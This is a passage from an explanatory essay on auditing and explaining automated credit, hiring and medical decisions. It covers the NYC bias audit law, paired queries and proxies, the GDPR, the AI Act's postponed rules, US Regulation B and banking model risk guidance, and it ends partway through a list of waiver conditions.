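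The law also sets no pass mark. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law doesn't require employers to take any particular action on a bad result. Claims of discrimination go to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A bias audit under this law is thus closer to a measurement, which another body may later compare with a criterion.

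In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published results and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. That doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that it doesn't cover their software, as Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024).

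Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The true figures are uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them might belong to group a, then the selection rate for that group lies between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In another of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. If the 250 other applicants it assessed, whose race or sex was unknown, were all black, the true ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27. That assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues say of their own calculation, in which 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the known ones, the figure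 was 28%.

The rules also let auditors pool data from different employers and jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. Each job has a ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1.00. Using the median can also hide differences. If equal shares of men and women score above the median but an employer interviews only the top tenth, the published ratio may have little to do with who gets an interview. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which provides no information about how the tool treats people.

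The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached DCWP. The Comptroller also reviewed 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already checked, and found at least 17 potential problems where DCWP had found one.

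These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Enforcement may be getting tougher under a new commissioner. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has more staff and a new analytics division, and that it lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities.

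Complete data, separate figures for each job and a competent supervisor would fix most of these problems, none of which comes from a lack of explanations. Even then, an applicant with a low culture-fit score would not know why they received it.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Unlike ProPublica, the bank's auditor can submit invented applications. In a paired query, the auditor sends the model two applications that differ only in one attribute, such as nationality, and compares the scores. If the scores differ, that attribute affected them, and the auditor has learned something about why the model scores applications as it does without inspecting its internals. Researchers have long tested employers similarly, by sending out pairs of fictitious CVs with different names.

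The auditor should compare scores as well as decisions. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that gives the same scores, except that it deducts 6 points from foreign nationals who earn less than 30 thousand euros and have drawn more than 60% of their limit. The applicant's score would fall from 59 to 53, but the bank would refuse the application either way. Comparing scores can also miss the deduction. If 2% of the auditor's test applicants have such incomes and debts, there is a 13% chance that 100 random pairs will include none of them. More pairs reduce this risk, but no number of pairs can prove that nationality never matters. An auditor who reads the bank's original formula can see immediately that nationality is not an input.

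Proxies, which are inputs that stand in for another attribute because the two are correlated, are a bigger problem. Suppose a tenth of the bank's applicants are recent immigrants, who have held their accounts for two years on average. The average for all applicants is eight years, so everyone else averages 8.67. The formula therefore gives recent immigrants 20 fewer points for account age, on average, than other applicants. An auditor who runs a paired query that changes only nationality will find no difference.

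The auditor could change account age along with nationality, because someone who had always lived in the country would probably have an older account. With an account age of 8.67 years instead of two, the applicant scores 79 and gets the loan. Both tests are accurate, but they give opposite results because only the first holds account age fixed. To choose between them, the auditor must decide whether account age is a legitimate reason to refuse someone a loan. That requires data on whether people with new accounts miss more repayments, and perhaps on whether another input would predict missed repayments equally well with less harm to immigrants.

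Paired queries also cast doubt on the premise that only an explanation can show whether a system meets criteria about reasons. "With a different nationality, the applicant would have scored 6 points more" is a counterfactual statement, of the kind that explanation methods produce. If it counts as an explanation, the premise is nearly true by definition, but the conclusion is weak, because the auditor can produce the explanation and the bank only has to provide access. If "explanation" means an account that the bank supplies, or a description of the model's internal workings, the premise is false. The argument therefore supports giving auditors query access, along with a way to find out which inputs are responsible when a paired query shows no difference but the groups' results still differ. It doesn't support a general duty on providers to attach explanations to their outputs.

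### Accuracy first

Some critics think explanations matter much less than all this suggests. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to one of them, the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that medicine should put accuracy first and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Theories that explained a treatment have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. If an opaque system finds 95 of 100 tumours and an interpretable one finds 90, choosing the interpretable one means missing five more.

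Hatherley and colleagues accept that this defeats the case for a total ban on opaque systems, but they don't think accuracy is enough. Patients benefit only if doctors respond well to a system's output, and doctors may ignore a system they can't understand. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious regions, which the pathologists would then judge themselves. Hatherley and colleagues also question whether the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is real.

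Accuracy can also mislead when decisions based on a model change the outcome it predicts. A test on more of the same hospital's records would have confirmed what the pneumonia model had learned about asthma, but a hospital that used the model to send patients with asthma home would have taken away the fast treatment that kept them alive. A clinical trial might have revealed this, with some harm to the patients in it. Doctors could see the danger just by reading the model's rule about asthma.

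Hatherley and colleagues expect little from post-hoc explanations. If a program highlights part of a scan, a doctor who disagrees with its diagnosis still has little reason to change their mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. Researchers can test the claim about accuracy by comparing outcomes for teams that get explanations and teams that don't. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

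London's argument works best where people mainly want a result. A citizens' jury study cited by Hatherley and colleagues found that participants were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. A patient who recovers rarely has a complaint about the reasoning behind the treatment, but a refused borrower can have one even if the bank predicts repayment very well on average, because the bank may have used a forbidden ground or someone else's data. London gives good reasons to care more about outcomes in medicine, but those reasons don't show that outcome evidence can settle complaints about how a decision was made.

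### Whether people meet the same standard

Another objection is that nobody demands this much of human decision-makers. John Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, write that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations" and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer who refuses the applicant might sincerely blame the high utilisation when the applicant's accent on the telephone made the difference. If a supervisor would accept the officer's written reasons, it seems unfair to reject an opaque model for not providing better ones.

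The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have replied that algorithms should, in some situations, meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Auditing gives two further reasons to treat them differently. An auditor can rerun a model with only one input changed, but a loan officer remembers the first application and may guess the purpose of the second. Because better evidence is available for the model, it is reasonable to ask for it. A single model may also decide every application a bank receives, so one bad rule affects far more people than one biased employee.

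The objection is right that a fluent explanation of a decision proves little, whether a person or an AI system gives it. But an auditor could respond by trusting loan officers less. Paired applications and comparisons of refusal rates can test human decisions too. Loan officers should have faced these checks, and a bank that replaces them with software shouldn't be exempt.

### Validation and safeguards instead

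Instead of explanations, a bank could offer an auditor other safeguards, such as testing the model on new applicants, tracking who repays, limiting the size of the loans it decides on, and letting staff overrule it. Some financial supervisors are open to less explainable models if such safeguards are in place. For several of the errors in the loan case, safeguards like these would work better than an explanation. For example, comparing the recorded utilisation with a bank statement would have exposed the false 70%. An appeal would let the applicant present ten years of repayments from abroad.

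But the safeguards work only if somebody knows when to use them. An employee who can overrule the model but sees only the number 59 can't tell which refusals to look at again. Validation is similarly limited to the conditions that someone thought to test. A test on ordinary prose would have exposed the text classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", but people had no reason to run one until they saw the LIME explanation. Even an explanation that isn't reliable enough to be evidence can suggest to an auditor what to test.

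### Which questions need an explanation

For the questions an auditor might ask about the refused loan, the need for an explanation depends on what would count as an answer.

| Question | What can answer it | Is an explanation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model in force give 59 for the recorded figures? | Running the stored version again | No |
| Were the recorded figures true? | Bank statements and other source documents | No |
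| Do refusals or errors differ between groups? | Decisions, repayments and group membership for many applicants | No |
| Did the bank follow a policy that it wrote as an exact rule? | Comparing the rule with decisions on real and invented applicants | No |
| Would another nationality have changed this score? | A paired query | Only the counterfactual that the query itself produces |
| Which inputs cause a difference between groups? | The formula, or a faithful explanation of a complex model | Yes |
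| Was the reason in the refusal letter the one that lowered the score? | The formula or a faithful explanation, with a stated reference group | Yes |
| Is it right to count account age against newcomers? | Repayment data, alternative models and a standard of fairness | Yes, to show how much account age matters, but not sufficient |

An auditor can save work by starting with records and outcomes and asking for explanations once there is a difference or a disputed reason to account for. That order doesn't suit the applicant, who sees only one decision and may need an explanation to know whether there is anything to dispute.

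## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

The refused applicant can't send paired queries to the bank's model or compare refusal rates, so they depend on what the law makes the bank disclose. Some laws entitle the applicant to an explanation of the refusal. Others require the software's provider to describe the system to the bank, or require both the provider and the bank to keep records for a supervisory authority. Which duties apply can depend on where the bank operates, whether an employee took part in the decision, and when the bank began using the software.

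### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank, for example, may make such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

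These rules left a gap for credit scores, because one company often calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

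According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, the dispute was mainly about whether a score is a decision. The court held that a score is a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract, the National Law Review reports. If a score were not a decision, the lender would have to explain a score without knowing how it was calculated, while the agency that did know would owe no explanation.

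The court didn't say what counts as relying "strongly" on a score. Suppose a lender's staff review every application that scores below the threshold. If they approve five out of 1,000, the score effectively decides, but if they approve 300, the lender can argue that its staff do. An auditor therefore needs a record of how often staff overrule the score before deciding which legal duties to test.

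In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court turned to what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court had made a final ruling that the agency broke the GDPR by not explaining the logic behind the check. But when CK tried to enforce that ruling, the court handling enforcement didn't know what the agency had to hand over.

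The CJEU answered that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank could tell the refused applicant that utilisation of 48% instead of 70% would have been enough for approval.

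An auditor would rather have the formula, because anyone can use it to recompute the score of 59. A few sentences may serve the applicant better, but they are harder to check. The GDPR partly makes up for this by also entitling the applicant to a copy of their personal data. If the bank writes only that an income of 39 thousand euros would have led to approval, the applicant can still see from the copy that the bank recorded the wrong utilisation.

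Trade secrets no longer justify a flat refusal to explain. A company that wants to withhold information from an applicant, such as its model's weights, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The judgment also rules out national laws that decide the outcome in advance, such as an Austrian provision that generally excluded access to trade secrets. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary from CDBF, concludes that the company must explain its algorithm but need not publish it ("must not" in the translated title means "need not").

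Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, people lack the expertise to read them, or the algorithms are too complex for anyone to follow. The judgment addresses secrecy by allowing confidential review and lack of expertise by requiring plain language. It does little about complexity. If the bank's own developers can't follow their neural network, ordering them to describe the principles it applied doesn't give them a way to find out.

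### Consumer credit when an employee also decides

The bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. For consumer loans, that no longer avoids a duty to explain. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision isn't based solely on that processing.

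When a lender uses automated processing to assess an application, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects the application after an automated assessment, it must tell the consumer so and explain how to contest the result.

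The directive suits the refused applicant better than the GDPR does, because it lets the applicant use the explanation to seek a new decision. An applicant who learns that the bank recorded utilisation of 70% can show a statement with the correct 40% and ask the bank to score the application again. However, the directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 to consumers, so a shopkeeper who wants a business loan must rely on other rules. Each country also implements the directive through its own law, so an auditor has to test the bank against the national version.

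Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive takes a similar approach for people who work through apps. Dirutigliano and Baldini describe it as a detailed right to human review that includes an explanation. If an app suspends a driver's account, the driver therefore doesn't have to prove that no employee was involved.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, many of which appear in a list called Annex III. Systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals are among them, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Articles 11 to 14 set out four duties that bear on explanation:

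- Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. It covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and how the provider tested it. Authorities are the intended readers.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it operated.
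- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must cover accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and overrule it.

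These four articles do not entitle the applicant to anything, but they produce material that an auditor needs and an applicant would rarely think to request, such as the developers' reason for predicting missed repayments instead of profit.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, not for credit scoring, so it doesn't expressly require the bank to log the three inputs and the version of the formula. It generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an auditor who arrives in November to examine a refusal from March could find that the logs have been deleted. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law requires, which may preserve them for longer.

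### The postponement and Article 86

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Both the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act.

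The date change applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, so the individual right to an explanation, which is in a later chapter, kept its original date. This right, in Article 86, applies when a deployer makes a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure.

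There is a reasonable argument that a refused applicant can already use Article 86. It uses Annex III to identify the systems it covers, and the legislators didn't postpone that annex. The official reasons for the delay also don't apply well to Article 86, since a bank doesn't need a European technical standard to tell someone why it refused a loan.

But a system must also be "high-risk", and Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in Section 1 and was postponed. The legislators evidently looked closely at Article 6, because they exempted its paragraph on the Commission's guidelines from the delay. They could have exempted the classification rule too. They also postponed Article 6(3), which excuses Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. If Article 86 applied without that exception, deployers of fairly harmless systems would have to give explanations only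 until December 2027, which nobody can have intended.

The amended Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", which is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Apart from its outright prohibitions and some special cases, the Act applies to the operators of these systems, including deployers such as the bank, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every Annex III system in use today entered service before then, so it seems no bank would yet owe an explanation under Article 86.

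The wording is imperfect because other parts of Chapter III already apply. But the recital on this grace period ties it to the start of "the relevant provisions", which suggests the postponed sections. Applicants therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, although it has formally applied since August 2026.

If the bank puts its formula into service in 2026 and never significantly changes the design, Article 86 still won't cover its refusals in 2028. Switching to a neural network that year would bring the bank under the Act. Lawyers are likely to argue about the cases in between, such as retraining the same type of model on new data. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

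The delay to Article 86 matters less for consumer loans, because the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive together now cover most loan refusals. A job applicant may lose more, because Article 86 was written to cover cases where a recruiter reads a program's ranking and then makes a real choice. That decision isn't solely automated, so the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't cover it, and no consumer credit rule applies.

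### Who can ask for more than the applicant

The AI Omnibus also strengthened authorities' powers to demand information. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems and to explain them. It can also appoint outside auditors and make companies preserve data and documents. It supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

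The bank's credit score is outside the AI Office's remit, because financial supervisors normally oversee high-risk systems that banks use in financial services. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally. If an equality authority suspected the bank of disadvantaging recent immigrants, it could get records that no applicant would receive, provided it needed them for its work.

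Consumer groups also want applicants to get more. BEUC, the European umbrella body for consumer organisations, asks for official guidelines on Article 86 in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, fixed time if they think they owe no explanation. It also wants explanations that suggest a breach of the Act to lead to a complaint to the market surveillance authority.

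Unprompted explanations would help, since applicants who don't know that software scored them won't ask about it. BEUC also expects an explanation to reveal whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation, which is too much to expect from an explanation of one decision. The bank could correctly tell the applicant how all three inputs affected the score without revealing anything about its training data. Evidence of poor validation would be in the technical documentation, which goes to authorities. An applicant who suspects a problem needs a complaint procedure in which the authority examines that documentation.

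### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for an adverse decision, whether a person or a program made it. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision, and must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

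Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for an adverse decision. "You did not reach the qualifying score" isn't specific enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal one, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to credit. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention a finding that dog ownership correlates with lower creditworthiness. A lender that scored applicants on this would have to say so, but it wouldn't have to explain how or why dog ownership counted against them.

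The commentary also covers the choice of reference group, which most laws on explanation don't cover. It describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that, on average, people just above the pass mark earn 31,000 euros, have drawn 56% of their credit limit and have held their accounts for three years, which gives 72 points.

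| Comparison | Income | Utilisation | Account age | First reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −7 | −10 | −18 | Account age |
| Applicants just above the threshold | −3 | −7 | −3 | Utilisation |

The bank may use either comparison, or another method that gives substantially similar results, and it doesn't have to tell the applicant which method it used. The two letters would suggest quite different next steps to the applicant. The bank could also list all three inputs, since the commentary discourages only lists of more than four reasons. That letter would be accurate, but it would apply to almost anyone the bank turned down.

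The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explained in two circulars how the rule applied to AI. In 2022, it stated that lenders couldn't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that relied on them had to be able to validate their accuracy. In 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason wasn't there. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

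The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, so lenders face the same legal risk for wrong explanations as before. But an auditor can no longer cite the bureau's demand for validation as current guidance, and has to base it on the requirement that lenders give the actual reasons for their decisions. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned unintentional discrimination, discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

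Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, covered important decisions beyond credit, including those about jobs, housing and insurance. As passed, it required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and how much the AI system contributed, and the types and sources of data it used. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The refused applicant could have used these rights to challenge the false 70%. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and addressed the subject again in 2026 with SB 26-189, so an auditor has to take the current duties from the later act.

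### The United Kingdom after the 2025 data law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on almost any lawful ground, though tighter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

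The new articles apply when no human has meaningful involvement in the decision. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal wouldn't count as meaningfully involved. The organisation has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, much the same question that SCHUFA's scores raised. British courts may take the CJEU's two judgments into account but don't have to follow them, because both came after Brexit. A bank in London therefore can't be as sure as one in Vienna how much detail its explanations need.

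| Duty | Who receives the explanation | What triggers it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person concerned | A request about a solely automated decision with significant effects | Data protection authority, courts |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The consumer | A request after a credit assessment that involved automated processing | National credit authority, courts |
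| AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 | Authorities, through documentation and logs | Placing a high-risk system on the market and using it, in general from December 2027 | Market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The deployer and its staff | The same | Market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | A significant adverse decision based on an Annex III system's output | Market surveillance authority |
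| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The applicant | A refusal or other adverse decision on credit | Federal agencies, courts |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The person concerned | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Data protection regulator, courts |

### Which methods could meet which duties

None of these laws names LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on these methods concentrates on technical metrics instead of compliance, so an auditor has to connect the methods to the legal requirements.

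*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to match explanation methods to legal duties systematically. It connects the two through properties of explanations, such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A legal expert on the team grouped the AI Act's duties by criteria such as who receives the explanation and whether it concerns one output or the whole system. The team then worked out which properties each duty requires and ranked the methods by how well they provide those properties.

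A ranking like this could help a bank choose a method, but an auditor has to judge the particular explanation in the file. Even if SHAP ranks highly for a legal duty, the bank may have run it with too few samples or an unsuitable reference group. Because presentation varies between sectors and cultures, the paper also leaves out how organisations present explanations, though this could determine whether an explanation is useful to a refused applicant.

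*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines European and partly German law on company directors' duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. It finds that each area requires different properties of explanations and that current methods don't fully satisfy any of them. The methods' main weaknesses are correctness and the lack of confidence estimates. If a sampling method scores utilisation at −10 and income at −9, the bank needs to know the margin of error before it tells an applicant which factor mattered more.

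Counterfactuals fit the duties towards applicants fairly well. They are short, they disclose no weights, and the CJEU has endorsed something similar. Running the model on the altered figures also shows directly whether a counterfactual is true, even for a neural network. This counts against the argument in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, so the right to an explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. That concern is fair for LIME, but a counterfactual such as "with utilisation of 48%, the score would have been 70" is not an approximation.

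One counterfactual still doesn't describe the principles the bank applied. The applicant would learn that 48% was enough, but not that account age counted at all. Douglas's argument is stronger here, because a complex model may have no description that is both short and correct. With an interpretable model, the bank could state the three inputs, which way each one counts and the applicant's own figures, and a data protection authority could check that statement against the formula.

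Attributions are the natural choice for American refusal letters. When a score is a plain sum, as the bank's is, the first method in Regulation B's commentary gives the same figures as SHAP does when its reference group is all applicants. A counterfactual is a poor substitute because the change it describes may involve a factor that did little to lower the score.

| Duty | What could meet it | What it would leave open |
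|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The data used, a description of how each input counts, and a counterfactual | Whether the description is faithful, if the model is complex |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The same, plus how the score affected the decision | The review itself, which needs an employee with the power to change the result |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Documentation | Why the system refused a particular person |
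| AI Act, Article 12 | Logs | Why the recorded inputs led to the recorded output |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions for use, with an explanation tool whose limits staff know | Whether staff catch errors in practice |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A counterfactual or an attribution for the system's part, and staff notes for the rest | The employee's reasons, if nobody wrote them down |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | An attribution with a permitted comparison | What would have been enough for approval |
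| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The data used and a counterfactual | Human intervention and the outcome of a challenge |

Methods that explain a model's score aren't enough when a person made the final decision. Suppose an employee sees the score of 59, reads the application and refuses the loan partly because the applicant has just changed jobs. SHAP can show how much each input contributed to the score, but not how the job change affected the employee's decision. Article 86 covers the main elements of the decision, so the bank would have to ask the employee for their reasons, preferably on the day of the decision.

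These methods also cannot show that a refusal was lawful. Górski's broad reading of the right to an explanation would at least require the bank to argue that its refusal was justified. Under the narrower reading, the bank can accurately explain that account age lowered the applicant's score by 18 points, but an applicant who suspects discrimination still has to find someone with access to the bank's records on other people.

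## What financial supervisors and technical standards require

Banking supervisors have access to a bank's model and its files on other applicants. They judge much of what they find under model risk management, the controls a bank uses to avoid losses and bad decisions caused by its models. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have written comparable documents for organisations of all kinds.

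Most of these texts regulate what an organisation does rather than what its explanations contain. If a rule only requires the bank to have a policy for explaining refusals, the bank can comply and still give wrong explanations. It would, however, break a rule that required the points it reports for each input to match an independent recalculation.

### The steps of model risk management

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three American agencies issued jointly on 17 April, sets out the usual steps. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes simple arithmetic. This definition plainly covers a neural network. It might not cover the bank's three-input formula, although that would be hard to argue if the bank had used statistics to fit the weights to past repayments.

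Developers first state what the model is for, then build, test and document it. In their guidance, supervisors typically expect the documentation to cover the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Developers can write the formula's logic in one line and explain why a year of account age is worth 3 points. For a neural network, they can record the training data and the design, but they may be unable to write down how the network treats a two-year-old account.

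Validation comes next, normally before the bank uses the model. One part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as which borrowers repaid, and doesn't require knowing how the model works. Another part assesses conceptual soundness, or whether the design and assumptions make sense, which is much harder without that knowledge. Outcomes analysis could have missed the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, but a review of conceptual soundness would have caught it.

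"Effective challenge", which applies throughout, is the Federal Reserve's term for critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing to get them fixed. These experts have little to challenge if they know only that the applicant scored 59.

Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether it still performs as expected. Suppose an advertising campaign aimed at students lowers the average account age among applicants from eight years to five. The average score under the bank's formula falls from 94 to 85, and staff can see immediately that the whole drop comes from account age. With a neural network, they would need experiments or an attribution method to learn whether the applicants had changed or the model was misjudging a new kind of customer.

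Internal auditors then assess whether all these controls are rigorous and whether staff follow them. They generally don't repeat the validation, so they may confirm that the validators reviewed the model's explanations but not test any explanations themselves. In that case, they would probably not catch a mistake that the validators missed.

### How national guidance compared in 2025

In a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six documents on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly, but many provisions across the six depended on it. For example, the Emirati standards required a model's methodology to be clear to everyone involved, and the American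 guidance of 2011 said business staff should question a model's assumptions when its outputs made no sense.

The documents differed most on models bought from outside. Suppose the bank licenses its neural network from a vendor that won't disclose how it works. Under the Emirati standards, a model the bank doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose. The Japanese principles allowed the bank to validate it using the best information available, and the 2011 American guidance suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds) and comparison with other models. Only the Emirati rule gives an auditor a clear failure to report. Half the firms in a 2024 British survey said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.

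Complex models also have difficulty meeting requirements that were written without them in mind. Many guidelines require more checks on riskier models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that the guidelines therefore make explainability most important for the models that lack it. Documentation is of limited help, because people can reportedly follow no more than about seven rules at once.

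Rules about changing a model are also hard to apply when the model keeps learning from new data. The weight on account age might drift overnight from 3 to 2.9, lowering the refused applicant's score from 59 to 58.8. The guidance doesn't settle whether that is a new model that needs another review. Either way, an auditor can't reproduce the score without a record of the weight.

Rules for models that calculate capital, the money a bank must hold against losses, require estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have also pointed out that AI can produce counterintuitive estimates that are more accurate. A validator who enforced the rule strictly would reject some accurate estimates along with the errors. According to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the paper, strict application of existing guidance effectively prohibits the most advanced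 models.

### Accepting less explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to allow some exceptions, but they start from fairly strict requirements. For critical activities, supervisors could require either models that are explainable by design or explanation methods that are informative enough. Banks would set explainability standards for each use, and might need several methods because developers, customers and supervisors want to know different things. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing how the two perform in varied scenarios.

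A complex model that missed the standard could then get a waiver if it met these conditions:

- Its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models.
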